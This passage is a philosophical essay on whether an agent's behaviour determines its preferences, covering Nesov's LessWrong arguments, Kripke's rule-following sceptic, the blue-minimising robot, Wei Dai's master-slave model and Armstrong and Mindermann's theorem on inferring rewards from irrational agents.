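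All these agents have their preferences from the start, because someone writes the axioms that define U instead of deriving them from what the agent does. The formalism therefore provides no function f from behaviour to preference, and is no evidence for Nesov's claim that there is one. It does support the more modest claim that a preference can be exact even when its holder doesn't know what it recommends.

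### What people know about their own preferences

People are worse off than these agents, which at least have the axioms that define U. The contributor who questioned Nesov about fully specified preferences pointed out that designers can keep a machine's preferences separate from its memory and calculations. In people, every part of the mind influences the others. The contributor noted that hunger or tiredness could affect what someone concludes in a philosophical discussion about morality.

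If preferences can be fixed and unknown, someone can be sincere about what he wants and still be wrong. Suppose a man tells his solicitor that he wants his daughter to have the house, and that he wants his daughter and son to inherit equal amounts. The house is worth £300,000, he has £100,000 in savings, and neither child could pay the other to make up a difference. He knows all this but hasn't done the sum. Equal shares would be £200,000 each, and the house is worth more than that, so his two statements can't both describe the will he would most prefer. When the solicitor points this out, he immediately says they should sell the house. It seems natural to say that he had preferred equal shares all along, but hadn't noticed what they required.

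His word is still good evidence, though it is better on some questions than on others. If he says he likes strong tea, he is very probably right, since he has drunk it often and has little to work out. What he wants done with his estate depends on consequences he may not have considered, and what he wants for humanity in a thousand years depends on many more. He can be wrong about what he wants, but that doesn't make anyone else the authority on it. The solicitor can correct his arithmetic, but she hasn't worked out his preference either, and she has less evidence than he does.

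On Nesov's view, what the man says is also part of his behaviour, so it helps to fix his preference as well as being evidence of it. But it is only a small part, and the preference fixed by all of his behaviour may differ from what he says or from what he does on a single occasion.

Another LessWrong contributor denied that people have any true preferences behind their tendencies. On this view, people have different tendencies in different situations, and a "preference" is what we see when we try to sort these tendencies into categories. Someone who eats dinner at six every day can say that he prefers to eat at six, but he would be wrong to say that a stable preference causes him to do so. The contributor thought the best way to salvage the idea of preferences was to treat them as tendencies in reflective equilibrium, roughly those that remain once someone has thought them over and made them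 fit together.

In that case, the man in the solicitor's office had no preference for equal shares before he went in. He tended to favour his daughter when he thought about the house, and to treat his children alike when he thought about the money. He formed a preference only when he had to consider the two together. He couldn't have misreported a preference he didn't yet have, though what he said earlier may have been a poor prediction of his decision.

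The dinner example is a weaker objection to Nesov's view than it may seem, because Nesov doesn't infer preferences from actions alone. Also, on Grüne's account, a preference can be relevant to each dinner without being a separate cause of it.

The dispute about the will is harder to settle, because Nesov also defines a person's preference by what that person would want on reflection. If the man would have chosen equal shares however much he reflected, this was already true before he saw the solicitor, just as A = 1 was already true of the agent in Newcomb's problem before it finished its search. It then makes little difference whether we say he had the preference or was bound to form it. But suppose he would have left his daughter the house if the solicitor had begun by asking which of his children needed a home, so that his choice depends on how he reflects. Nesov's answer to Wei Dai ran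 into the same difficulty. The comparison with programs doesn't remove it, because nobody has given exact rules for how a person should reflect.

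## How an action can fall short of the preference

If the man in the solicitor's office had signed a will before anyone did the sum, he might have chosen a worse one, by his own standard, than he could have had. Nesov thought that every agent does such things, and he also thought that behaviour determines preference. He never set out in full how both can be true, but his remarks suggest an argument:

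1. The whole pattern of a system's behaviour, internal processes included, determines an ordering of the actions open to it.
2. The pattern can determine this ordering even if some of the actions the system performs don't come first in it.
3. A limited system does not always find the action that comes first, or does not manage to carry it out.

So some actions of a limited system fall short of its own preference.

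The argument rests mostly on the claim about limited systems, which already implies that they sometimes do something other than what they rank highest. It is unclear whether this is consistent with the claim that behaviour determines the ranking.

### Determination without identity

Suppose a café offers a woman tea or coffee on a hundred mornings, and she takes tea on 97 of them. One possible rule ranks the drink she takes more often above the other. Anyone with the same record gets the same ranking, so the record determines the ranking. Yet on three mornings she took the lower-ranked drink. Similarly, votes determine the winner of an election even though many people vote for someone else.

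This rule shows that behaviour can determine a ranking that some of the behaviour falls short of. It is still a poor account of preference, because she may have wanted coffee on those three mornings, and any mistake she made more than half the time would count as her preference.

Samuelson's definition doesn't allow an action to fall short of the preference, because preferring Y to X just means taking Y when both are on offer. That rules out error for a careful shopper, a drunk and a broken calculator alike, and "she did what she preferred" means only that she did it. Nesov's view therefore needs behaviour to determine preference without being identical to it.

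Behaviour determines preference as long as any two systems with the same behaviour have the same preference. A rule that ranked every system's options alphabetically would meet this condition, but the ranking would have nothing to do with the systems themselves. A defender of Nesov's view needs a rule that yields the system's own standard, and has to explain what makes it the system's own.

### Which actions are open to a limited system

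A chess player with thirty seconds left misses a checkmate and makes a weaker move. Someone might argue that she didn't fall short of her preference, because she played as well as anyone with her brain could have in thirty seconds, and a move she had no chance of finding was never open to her.

In a wide sense, every legal move is "open" to her, because she could physically make it; in a narrow sense, only the moves she could have found in time are open. Nesov's remark that even a superintelligence could not take only the most preferable actions depends on the wide sense. The wide sense also fits his idea of a preference as an ordering of all mathematically possible strategies, since the best of these may be one that no computer could find.

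It is very hard to deny that limited systems fall short in the wide sense. Whether they fall short in the narrow sense depends on the system. A chess program that made the best possible use of its hardware and its thirty seconds would never fall short in that sense, however badly it played. People fall short in both senses, because they often make mistakes they could easily have avoided.

### Sources of shortfall

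A woman wants to open a safe, and she has a reliable note giving the code as the smallest prime above a million. She can dial the right number, 1,000,003, as easily as any other, but she is in a hurry and dials 1,000,001, which isn't prime because it equals 101 × 9,901. Her action falls short of her preference because she did too little computation to work out the code from what she already knew.

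Suppose instead that she works out the right number, but her finger slips and she dials 1,000,006. This is faulty execution. The safe stays shut in both cases, and an observer who saw only the dial could not tell the slip from the bad arithmetic. An observer who also knew her internal processes could tell them apart, because she reached the right number only in the case where her finger slipped.

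It is less clear whether an action based on a false belief falls short of the preference. If the note had given the wrong code and she had every reason to trust it, she would have dialled the wrong number without reasoning badly. Whether she would have fallen short depends on whether her preference includes her prior, as it does in Nesov's notion. In the earlier umbrella example, the agent that puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent leaves its umbrella at home. If it then rains, the result is bad, but the action still came first in the agent's ranking.

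Now suppose that the sky is dark in the morning, and that the agent's prior gives a dark sky a probability of 90 per cent if it is going to rain and 10 per cent if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain is now

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Going without the umbrella now scores only 5, while carrying it scores 8. If the agent sees the sky but still believes that the chance of rain is 10 per cent, it leaves the umbrella behind and falls short by 3, whether or not it rains. So acting on a false belief can be a shortfall only if the belief doesn't follow from the agent's prior and its evidence. Someone who thought that a preference was only a utility function could say instead that leaving the umbrella behind falls short whenever it rains.

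Finally, suppose the safe contains cigarettes, which the woman locked away on Monday because she wanted to stop smoking. On Friday she opens it and smokes one, while still thinking that it would be better not to. Philosophers call this weakness of will. She has done the sum, dialled correctly and believed nothing false. On Samuelson's definition, she preferred to smoke. On Nesov's view, locking the packet away and thinking on Friday that she shouldn't open it are also behaviour, and they are evidence against that conclusion. But her craving is an internal process too, so anyone who defends this view has to explain why her resolution is part of her preference and her craving is only an obstacle to it.

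When a LessWrong contributor called Eby said that people identify with some of their motives and not with others, Nesov similarly asked what distinguishes the ones they identify with. Eby answered that these fit, or at least don't conflict with, the image people want to present to others. Someone who has learned that good people are honest will identify with his honest motives and blame the dishonest ones on a failure of will. Eby thought this habit had evolved because it helps to persuade others that a lapse was temporary. If Eby was right, the woman may believe that her resolution is the real her partly because this belief helps her present a good image to others. Another contributor argued that only the interests of the conscious mind deserve weight. The economist Robin Hanson and others thought this was biased against the unconscious mind and wanted a fair compromise between the two.

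*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* offers a model in which the woman need not have made a mistake. An agent in this model has a probability distribution over several sets of preferences, rather than one fixed set, and each action satisfies either one set drawn from the distribution or some combination of them. The woman could then lock up the cigarettes on Monday and smoke one on Friday without falling short on either day. The model can fit her choices, but it doesn't explain why she thinks on Friday that she is doing the wrong thing.

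### Kripke's objection

In all these examples except the last, it is natural to assume that the woman has a standard by which she did badly. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about meaning, gives a reason to doubt that facts about what she does, or would do, could supply that standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's, as it had struck him.

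Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out the puzzle. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. He is about to answer 125 when a sceptic asks how he knows that by "+" he used to mean plus rather than quus, where

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum he has done fits both plus and quus. If he used to mean quus by the plus sign and wants to go on using it as before, he should answer 5.

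An obvious reply is that he would have said 125 if anyone had asked him earlier. On this account, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A schoolboy who always forgets to carry, for example, adds 68 and 57 and gets 115. If he means whatever function fits his answers, then 115 is the right answer. It seems obvious that he means addition and gets it wrong, but a list of the answers he would give doesn't show which ones are wrong. Kripke asked of our dispositions, "is there anything that mandates what they ought to be?"

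The "ought" in this question may be less demanding than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a hypothetical prescription, one that depends on an aim. If the boy means plus and wants to answer correctly, he ought to say 125. Likewise, Nesov doesn't have to find a duty to take short routes in a program. He only has to show that the program has one standard rather than another, though this is what the sceptic doubts.

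### The route program again

When the two-digit route program takes a route of 110 km over one of 70 km, there are two ways to describe it:

- It aims to minimise length, and it has a fault that makes it lose the hundreds.
- It aims to minimise the last two digits of the length, and it has no fault.

Both descriptions fit every choice the program would make and every step of its working, since they describe the same code. Looking at the internal steps helped to distinguish this program from the rebate program, which works out the full totals first. It doesn't help in the same way here, because a faulty search for the shorter route and a correct search for the smaller last two digits consist of the same steps. Even if the code contained the note "find the shortest route", the sceptic could still ask why "shortest" in this program doesn't mean "having the smallest last two digits".

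Suppose the programmer now adds a routine that rechecks the sums. If the driver waits ten seconds before setting off, the routine adds up the segments again, this time keeping three digits, and switches to the other route if its total is smaller. A driver who leaves at once gets the 110 km route, while one who waits gets the 70 km route. It is now much more natural to call the first choice a mistake, because the program itself changes it if the driver waits.

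The sceptic can repeat his question about the routine. Perhaps the program aims for the smallest last two digits, and the routine is a fault that ruins its choices whenever the driver is slow. Or perhaps it aims for one thing in the first ten seconds and another after that. The routine also has a limit. Given routes of 1,050 km and 150 km, it keeps only the last three digits, 50 and 150, and picks the longer route. The sceptic can ask whether this is another mistake about length or a correct comparison of the last three digits. The programmer could add a further routine to check the first one, but the sceptic could ask the same question about that routine.

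Still, the routine overrides the original comparison, and never the other way round. That counts in favour of length, but it can't be decisive by itself. A man with a compulsion to wash his hands may decide that they are clean and then wash them again. His compulsion overrides his judgement, but few people would say that it shows what he really prefers. So the routine doesn't settle the matter unless there is some reason to treat its interventions as corrections.

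### Idealised conditions

One way to find such a reason is to ask what a system would do under better conditions. If the two-digit program loses the hundreds only because it has no room for them, with more memory it would compare 110 with 70 and take the shorter route. If its code explicitly discards the hundreds, more memory would change nothing. By this test, two programs that now make the same choices could have different preferences. Nesov himself appeals to ideal conditions in describing a person's preference as what the person would want on reflection with unlimited computing power.

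According to Henry Jackman's *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Kripke objects that there are many ways to enlarge a brain, and some might cause a person to calculate in a nonstandard way. If we allow only the enlargements after which he still adds correctly, we have assumed that he meant addition, which is what we were trying to show. Jackman adds that even if a drastically altered successor did mean plus, it's unclear how that would bear on what the person means now.

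The same problem arises for preference. An engineer could give the route program room for more digits but connect it so that the comparison ignores them. To say that this isn't an improvement, we need some idea of what would be one, and the most obvious answer, "whatever helps it find the shorter route", is circular.

For a simple machine, it may be possible to avoid the circularity. Its memory is a separate part, so someone can specify "the same code with a wider register" without mentioning routes. What the program would do with that register is then a plain fact about it. But the sceptic can still ask why its behaviour with a wider register should set the standard for its behaviour with the narrow one. For people, even specifying the enhanced version is harder, because nobody knows how to give a person a thousand times as much thinking power without changing anything else about them.

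### Best overall fit

Jackman thinks that Kripke attacked too simple a target. Kripke's opponent equates what someone means by a word with particular dispositions, such as how she is disposed to answer sums. Jackman prefers an approach associated with W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis, on which all of her uses and dispositions together determine what she means. An interpreter starts with all the sentences the speaker takes to be true and looks for the meanings that make the best overall sense of them. Philosophers call this radical interpretation, and Jackman uses "Charity" for whatever function leads from those sentences to the meanings. Charity plays the same part as the function f from behaviour to preference. It has the property that Nesov needs, because on every version of it some of what the speaker takes to be true turns out to be false.

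In Jackman's example, someone sees a raccoon in the distance in poor light and calls it a cat. This is a mistake because it conflicts with her more firmly entrenched dispositions. She would call the same animal a raccoon in better light, and she would insist that cats don't turn into raccoons when people shine a light on them. On this view, an error is a use of a word that conflicts with the rest of the speaker's use. The man in Kripke's puzzle can appeal to his disposition to answer 125. If the sceptic thinks that disposition was mistaken, he has to find more deeply entrenched facts that conflict with it. Finding them would only show that the man meant quus, so there would still be a fact about what he meant.

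Jackman also argues that if the possibility of error made dispositions irrelevant to meaning, as the objection from error claims, it would make past use irrelevant too, because people have actually made mistakes as well as being disposed to make them. A sceptic could then say that "plus" had always meant a function whose answer is zero for any two numbers, and that everyone had always applied it wrongly. Applied to preference, the same reasoning would let him say that someone who has eaten when hungry all her life has really preferred to starve, and has eaten by mistake each time. Jackman suspects that Kripke was thinking of puzzles about continuing a series such as 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, where the numbers already given can't be wrong, unlike a person's past use of a word.

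On this approach, whether an action is a mistake depends on what else the system does. Nothing else the original two-digit program does conflicts with taking the 110 km route, so by Jackman's standard it has made no mistake. A driver who thinks it got a sum wrong is relying on her own purposes, or on the programmer's. Once the program has the routine, its behaviour does conflict, and length fits the system as a whole better. A human navigator who forgot to carry would have many more dispositions that conflict with his choice. He would groan when he saw the signposts, apologise to the driver, and check the next sum twice. So a system may need fairly varied behaviour before it can fall short of a preference.

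Kripke's other main objection was that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to give their sum. A function could agree with plus for all the smaller numbers and differ after that. Preference faces a worse form of this difficulty, since an ordering of strategies covers pairs of strategies far too large for anyone to compare. Jackman points out that we have other relevant dispositions. Asked to add 1 to an enormous number that ends in 7, we would change the 7 to an 8 without reading the earlier digits. Similarly, someone could compare two plans that are too long to read if she knew they differed only in whether her daughter survived.

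This won't help with every pair of plans. Jackman admits that his reply is only a start, and he accepts that use may not determine an exact boundary for a word like "red". Preferences may well be more like "red" than "plus" in this respect.

The approach needs some measure of fit, and the choice of measure can determine the result. One method described on LessWrong uses part of the evidence to infer what a mind prefers, then uses that preference to judge how capable the mind is. An observer who began with the two-digit program's trips under 100 km would infer that it preferred short routes, then conclude from the longer trips that it was bad at sums. If she inferred its preference from all the trips, she might decide that it preferred routes whose lengths had small last digits and that it always found them.

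*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a more general objection. People use empathy to infer each other's goals and how rational they are, which makes them better at predicting each other, but the essay argues that this is a fact about the interpreters and not about the world. To someone who already understands anger, "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of thunder, though it is much more complex than electromagnetism. For an observer without human empathy, the simplest account of human behaviour might be that everyone is fully rational. The best explanation of the schoolboy who never carries would then be that he meant not to carry.

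A defender could answer that other criteria matter besides simplicity. Jackman lists several candidates, including the truth of what the speaker believes, the coherence of the whole, and how psychologically typical the speaker turns out to be. These can favour addition over the boy's strange function. However, the defender then has to explain why one of these criteria is the right one, and can't just say that it gives the answers we expect. There is also a formal argument that behaviour fits many combinations of preference and error equally well.

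Internal processes might rule out some otherwise acceptable interpretations. *'Kripke's Near Miss' and Some Other Considerations On Rule Following* concedes that no mental state on its own could be a secure basis for meaning, but argues that facts about a person's past mental life might still make it clear that he meant plus. This supports Nesov's decision to count thoughts as behaviour, but it doesn't provide the measure of fit.

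### Self-correction

The system's own corrections could provide the measure, which would at least depend less on an outsider's taste. Jackman's preferred version of Charity works roughly like this. It assigns the meanings that would make true the beliefs the speaker would still hold after an idealised process of revision. How central a belief is depends on how willing she would be to give it up if she knew about all the conflicts.

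Adapted to preference, the proposal would choose the ordering that best fits the choices a person would stand by once she had noticed how they conflict. The woman who dialled 1,000,001 would disown that choice once someone showed her that the number wasn't prime. The schoolboy would disown 115 if he counted out the sum in matches. This gives a reason to call these actions mistakes without relying on what an observer would have wanted. It explains the smoker less well, because on Monday she regrets having smoked, but on Friday night, with a cigarette in her hand, she may regret having locked her cigarettes up.

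Self-correction can also go wrong. A man might withdraw a good choice because his friends laughed at it, and Eby's account of motives suggests that this is common. To exclude such cases, we would have to specify the conditions under which people correct themselves well, which brings back the problem of ideal conditions. But the problem is smaller here, because the proposal only needs conditions in which someone notices her conflicts and isn't under pressure, while Nesov's talk of unlimited computing power makes preference depend on what a very different being would choose. Self-correction therefore seems to work best as a part of overall fit, where a system's corrections count for more than its hurried choices but don't always override them.

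### Signal and noise

In 2009 Nesov discussed errors with another LessWrong contributor, who thought of a person's preferences as arrows between possible situations, each marking one situation as better or worse than another. The arrows don't connect every pair, and some go round in circles. A utility function needs a ranking that covers every pair and has no circles. Producing one requires changing the arrows, and different methods will destroy different parts of what the person preferred. The contributor saw no reason to think that any one method was right.

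Nesov answered that the contributor was confusing preference with choice, which is prone to whim. The contributor replied, "Whims are all we can observe." Nesov pointed out that the usual evidence is yes-or-no answers to questions in English. Such questions greatly simplify what someone is choosing between, and people make mistakes in answering them, so inconsistent answers might be noise. He thought it made no sense "to define signal as signal with noise". He said that if he realised he had made an error, he would prefer that nobody counted it as correct by definition.

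The contributor wanted at least a conceptual way to tell the signal from the noise, and asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading distorts. Nesov said that he didn't understand market prices well enough to use the analogy and wasn't proposing a solution. He claimed only that the correct answer to a question about preference differs from the answer someone gives. He thought that formalising the answers people actually give would be trivial starting from physics, but that formalising the correct ones was a large part of the problem of Friendly AI.

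Even if there is no true price behind the prices at which people trade, a trader can still make a mistake, for example by typing an offer to sell a thousand shares for £1 each when she meant to sell one share for £1,000. This is a mistake because of what she wanted to do, not because of any fact about the market. The example supports Nesov's claim that there are errors, but it explains this error by appealing to the trader's preference, so it leaves open the contributor's question of how to tell which of a person's responses express a preference.

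Mathematics offers one way to break a circle of preferences. In a later discussion, another contributor noted that a set of arrows with strengths attached always splits into a part that comes from a utility function and a part that only goes round in circles, and that the split is unique. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee with strength 6, coffee to cocoa with strength 5, and cocoa to tea with strength 1. Differences in utility would add up to 0 around the circle, but these add up to 12. Subtracting 4 from each leaves

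- tea above coffee by 2,
- coffee above cocoa by 1,
- cocoa above tea by −3, which puts tea above cocoa by 3.

Utilities of 3 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for cocoa fit these exactly. The answer about cocoa and tea is the one that goes against this ranking.

But subtracting the same amount from each answer treats all three as equally reliable. If the answer about cocoa and tea is ten times as reliable as the others, only a tenth as much should be subtracted from it as from each of them, which splits the 12 into about 5.7, 5.7 and 0.6. Now cocoa comes first, tea second and coffee last, and the mistaken answer is the one about coffee and cocoa. Someone therefore has to decide how likely each answer is to be wrong before the calculation can identify the noise.

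Nesov was right that inconsistent answers don't prove an inconsistent preference behind them, just as three different thermometer readings in a minute don't prove that the room has three temperatures. The contributor was right that calling the differences noise assumes a single temperature. We can check that assumption with a better thermometer. Asking the same person again helps with random slips, which tend to cancel out, but not with an error the person makes every time.

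### Wei Dai's question about errors

Wei Dai also saw two problems in syntactic preference, one of which was this difficulty of telling true preferences from the effects of errors and limited computing power. He observed that an agent works out the best strategy it can from an underlying preference about the real world. If someone could translate that preference directly into one about mathematical structures, they would bypass the limits and errors without having to identify each one.

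Nesov said he had reached this latest conceptual milestone only a few days earlier. He took the problem to be how an agent would reason about whether its own hardware might be corrupt. Human preference is largely about the consequences of actions in the world, and the agent's hardware is part of the world. A machine with a human preference would therefore look after its hardware because of what would happen if the hardware failed, and nobody would have to define which object its hardware was. He thought such a machine could also move safely to better hardware and discard the old.

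People do behave this way. Someone who knows she gets careless when tired may ask a colleague to check her figures. But Nesov's answer is about a machine that already has the right preference, whereas Wei Dai had asked how to obtain that preference from a person who makes mistakes. Suppose someone examined the two-digit route program, wrongly concluded that it preferred the smallest last two digits, and built a powerful machine with this preference. The machine would guard its hardware just as carefully, to keep choosing the 110 km route.

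Nesov's answer suggests a source of evidence. If people care about their own errors, the precautions they take against them are behaviour that a method for extracting preferences could use. The woman who asks her colleague to check her figures shows that she doesn't want to stand by whatever total she first writes down. Such precautions are again a form of self-correction, arranged in advance, and they cover only the mistakes that people expect to make.

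Wei Dai's own suggestion would also cover unexpected mistakes, because it starts from the preference that goes into the calculation and ignores what comes out. It requires the system to store that preference separately from the calculation. For example, a program might have a line that defines a route's score as its full length, followed by a faulty procedure for finding the lowest score. Someone could copy that line without the procedure. The two-digit program has no such line, and it's doubtful that a human brain has one.

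## Whether behaviour settles on exactly one preference

If no line of code specifies a system's preference, someone has to infer it from everything the system does. On Nesov's view, a system's preference is a function of its behaviour, Pref(s) = f(Beh(s)), so there should be exactly one correct result for each system. But some systems behave in ways that no ranking seems to fit, and others behave in ways that fit many. If all behaviour fits some ranking, then every system has a preference, including a rock.

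### Choosing in a circle

A commenter on LessWrong described a program that outputs A when offered A and B, B when offered B and C, and C when offered C and A. Someone resets it after each offer, so it can't remember earlier ones. If the program always takes the option with the higher utility, no utility function over A, B and C can reproduce these choices, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), as with the earlier circle of tea, coffee and cocoa. If the program may take either of two options with equal utility, the choices require only U(A) ≥ U(B) ≥ U(C) ≥ U(A). This holds only when all three utilities are equal, and a function that assigns equal utilities would fit any other program equally well.

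Another commenter replied that a utility function for the program was easy to write down. It gives 1 to remembering an offer of A and B and choosing A, 0 to remembering the same offer and choosing B, and so on. This function applies to histories of offers and choices instead of to A, B and C themselves, and there is one like it for every system. For a strategy s, a history of inputs h and an action a, define

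U(h, a) = 1 if a = s(h), and 0 otherwise.

The strategy s always takes the action with the highest utility, because U gives 1 to whatever s does. A broken calculator and the two-digit route program each maximise a function of this kind, so nothing either does counts as a mistake by its own function. These functions also don't help predict what a system will do, because writing one down requires already knowing the whole strategy.

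It is normal to care about histories. A woman who takes turns washing up with her brother, for example, cares who did it last night. Attributing a preference becomes empty when every possible function of histories is allowed, much as Sen's guest could never contradict herself if any difference between two menus made the apples on them count as different options.

Nesov's syntactic preference orders strategies, so circular choices among A, B and C don't rule it out. Three offers with two options each give 2³ = 8 strategies. Six of them match a ranking of A, B and C, and the other two are circular, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. An agent's preference could rank a circular strategy first, but we would need a reason to think it did.

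The internal steps might give a reason to think otherwise. If the offers always arrive in the order given above, a program that prints the first option on the list will make all three choices. It never compares A with B, so it seems to have no preference between them. Another program might store the values 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and have a fault that reverses the comparison whenever C comes first on the list. It makes the same choices, but it's natural to say that it ranks A above B and B above C, and gets the last offer wrong. The outputs alone can't show that the last choice is the error, because treating any one of the three as the error leaves a consistent ranking.

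### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's 2011 blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera across the scene and analyses the colour of what it sees. Whenever the blue component passes a threshold, the robot fires a laser at that spot. Anyone watching would conclude that it exists to destroy blue objects.

If the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, every time, without effect. If someone fits its camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots at yellow objects. One could say that it wants to minimise whatever registers as blue in its visual system, except holograms. Alexander thought that description was like overfitting a curve, bending a line to pass through every data point, random errors included. In his view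 the robot isn't minimising anything and only executes its program, though its builders may have wanted to destroy blue things.

One commenter answered that the robot is a control system, a device that acts to keep some quantity near a set value, in this case the number of blue objects near zero. A room full of holograms defeats the robot, but a control system is still a control system when a disturbance is too strong for it. Alexander replied that the blue robot would let anyone change its program, whereas a robot with a genuine goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it, because that would leave more terrorists alive.

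This is a demanding standard. A mother can want her children to be safe without taking precautions against a drug that would make her stop loving them, if she has never imagined such a drug. A weaker requirement seems enough for Alexander's purpose, namely that something that wants a result should change its methods when it learns that they don't produce it. The robot fails even this requirement, since Alexander imagines adding a module with human-level intelligence and teaching the module exactly how projectors work, and the robot still shoots at the hologram.

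Wei Dai asked what would change if a robot behaved the same way but did plan. His version models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour. Its utility function gives outcomes lower utility the more blue cells they contain. Since the two robots have the same strategy, a definition based on outputs must give both of them a preference or neither. On Nesov's view, only the planner need have one. But it is hard to say what the planner wants, because the real world isn't a flat grid of cells. Another commenter thought it wanted whichever action minimised blue in its own model, and that this rule probably matched no coherent utility function over the real world. The ontology problem therefore remains even though the robot's utility function is explicit.

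### A mind whose parts disagree

Alexander's intelligent module, if it could learn about the robot only by watching it, might decide that the robot's goal was to destroy blue things. Once the lens was fitted, the module would be ashamed to find itself shooting yellow things. The module's thoughts are part of the robot's behaviour in Nesov's sense, and they conflict with what the laser does.

Wei Dai had built a model of a similar conflict in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, as a test for proposals to extract people's preferences. The agent consists of a master, representing the unconscious parts of a mind, and a slave, representing the conscious parts. The master wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act, but it can give the slave pleasure and pain and rewrite the slave's values. The slave wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else the master has made it want.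 It controls what the agent does and says, and normally doesn't know what the master is doing.

A mathematician built like this sincerely says that he loves number theory for its own sake. When circumstances change, he suddenly thinks that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics. He doesn't know that the master has changed his values to gain more status.

Although the model specifies every relevant internal process, Wei Dai still saw three candidates for the agent's preference. If we treat the agent as one individual, the master's values look like the real ones and the slave resembles a subroutine, whose task we wouldn't normally count as something the whole mind wants. The second candidate is the slave's values, since the slave runs the agent's life from day to day and may be the only conscious part. But extracting those values would give number theory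 before the mathematician's change of heart and politics afterwards. The third is a compromise between the two, which Hanson favoured, though Wei Dai wasn't sure what justified it. A commenter suggested that the slave could hold values the master would seldom need to adjust, but noted a drawback, since people often win allies by sincerely professing aims that their unconscious minds don't share.

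A defender of Nesov's view can accept all this, because the view is that a system's behaviour determines its preference, and there may be two systems here, each with its own preference. Which system a designer ought to serve is then a moral question that f doesn't have to settle. But the defender can no longer assume that one human body contains exactly one system.

Another commenter objected more generally that a physical description of the world contains no preferences, so ascribing one to an object is always a matter of interpretation. Wei Dai replied that we know, in principle, how to go from a utility function to an object, by programming an AI that maximises that function. We could therefore go backwards, by searching every possible implementation of every utility function for one that matches the object. Since people are far from perfect maximisers, the search would have to include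 flawed implementations. He recognised that two different utility functions might then match the same object, and that we would need a theory to determine which implementation was more flawed.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They assume that an observer already knows a person's whole strategy, which they call a policy π. It assigns an action to every state, and a state can include the whole history. The observer wants to split the policy into two parts:

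- A reward R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. It represents what the person wants.
- A planner p is a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. It represents all of the person's rationality, bias and confusion.

A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that reward and that way of planning would do exactly what the person does. According to the theorem, every reward belongs to some compatible pair. This is because, for any R, a planner p that returns π whatever reward it receives satisfies p(R) = π.

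A few pairs are available for every policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner p_π ignores the reward and returns π. This person wants nothing.
- The reward R_π gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This person is perfectly rational. R_π is the empty utility function over histories again.
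- The reward is −R_π, and the planner is −p_g, which always takes the action with the *lowest* reward. This person does the worst thing possible at every step.

Any other pair can also be reversed. Define −p as the planner that changes the sign of the reward and then plans as p would, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

so (−p, −R) is compatible too. For every account on which a man loves his children and mostly acts sensibly, another equally accurate account has him hating them and constantly bungling his attempts to harm them.

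The two-digit route program allows each of these readings. Let the reward for short routes be minus the length divided by 200, which stays between −1 and 0 as long as no segment is longer than 100 km. A faulty planner multiplies each reward by 200, drops the hundreds from the result, and takes the highest figure that remains. For routes of 110 and 70 km it gets −110 and −70, reduces them to −10 and −70, and takes the longer route, as the program does. Ties aside, all the pairs in this table produce every choice the program would make:

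| Reward for | Planner | Taking 110 km over 70 km is |
|---|---|---|
| Short routes | Drops the hundreds, then takes the best | An error |
| Small last two digits | Takes the best | Correct |
| Nothing | Returns the program's choices regardless | As good as anything else |
| Whatever the program does | Takes the best | Correct |
| Long routes | Changes the sign, drops the hundreds, then takes the best | Correct |

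On the last reading, the program prefers long routes. A long route therefore satisfies its preference, and the short trips are errors, even though drivers thought the program was working properly on them.

Researchers already knew that rewards are ambiguous in milder ways. Adding a constant to a reward, or doubling it, doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguities disappear when an observer sees the same agent acting optimally in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planners and rewards is worse, because an observer who knows the whole policy can already predict every action, so watching the agent further can't resolve it.

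### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer a simpler one. To make this exact, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of x. They argue that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

1. From any compatible pair, a program can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward. That takes one short instruction, so K(π) can't be much more than K(p, R).
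2. From the policy, a program can construct each degenerate pair with a few short instructions, such as "ignore the reward and follow π". So the complexity of a degenerate pair can't be much more than K(π).
3. Therefore no compatible pair is much simpler than the degenerate ones.

How much simpler one pair is than another depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stood for the right pair, but then the pair would be simple only because of the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as changing a sign or taking the best of several options. Counting running time as well doesn't help to identify the right pair, since ignoring the reward and following π takes no longer than following π.

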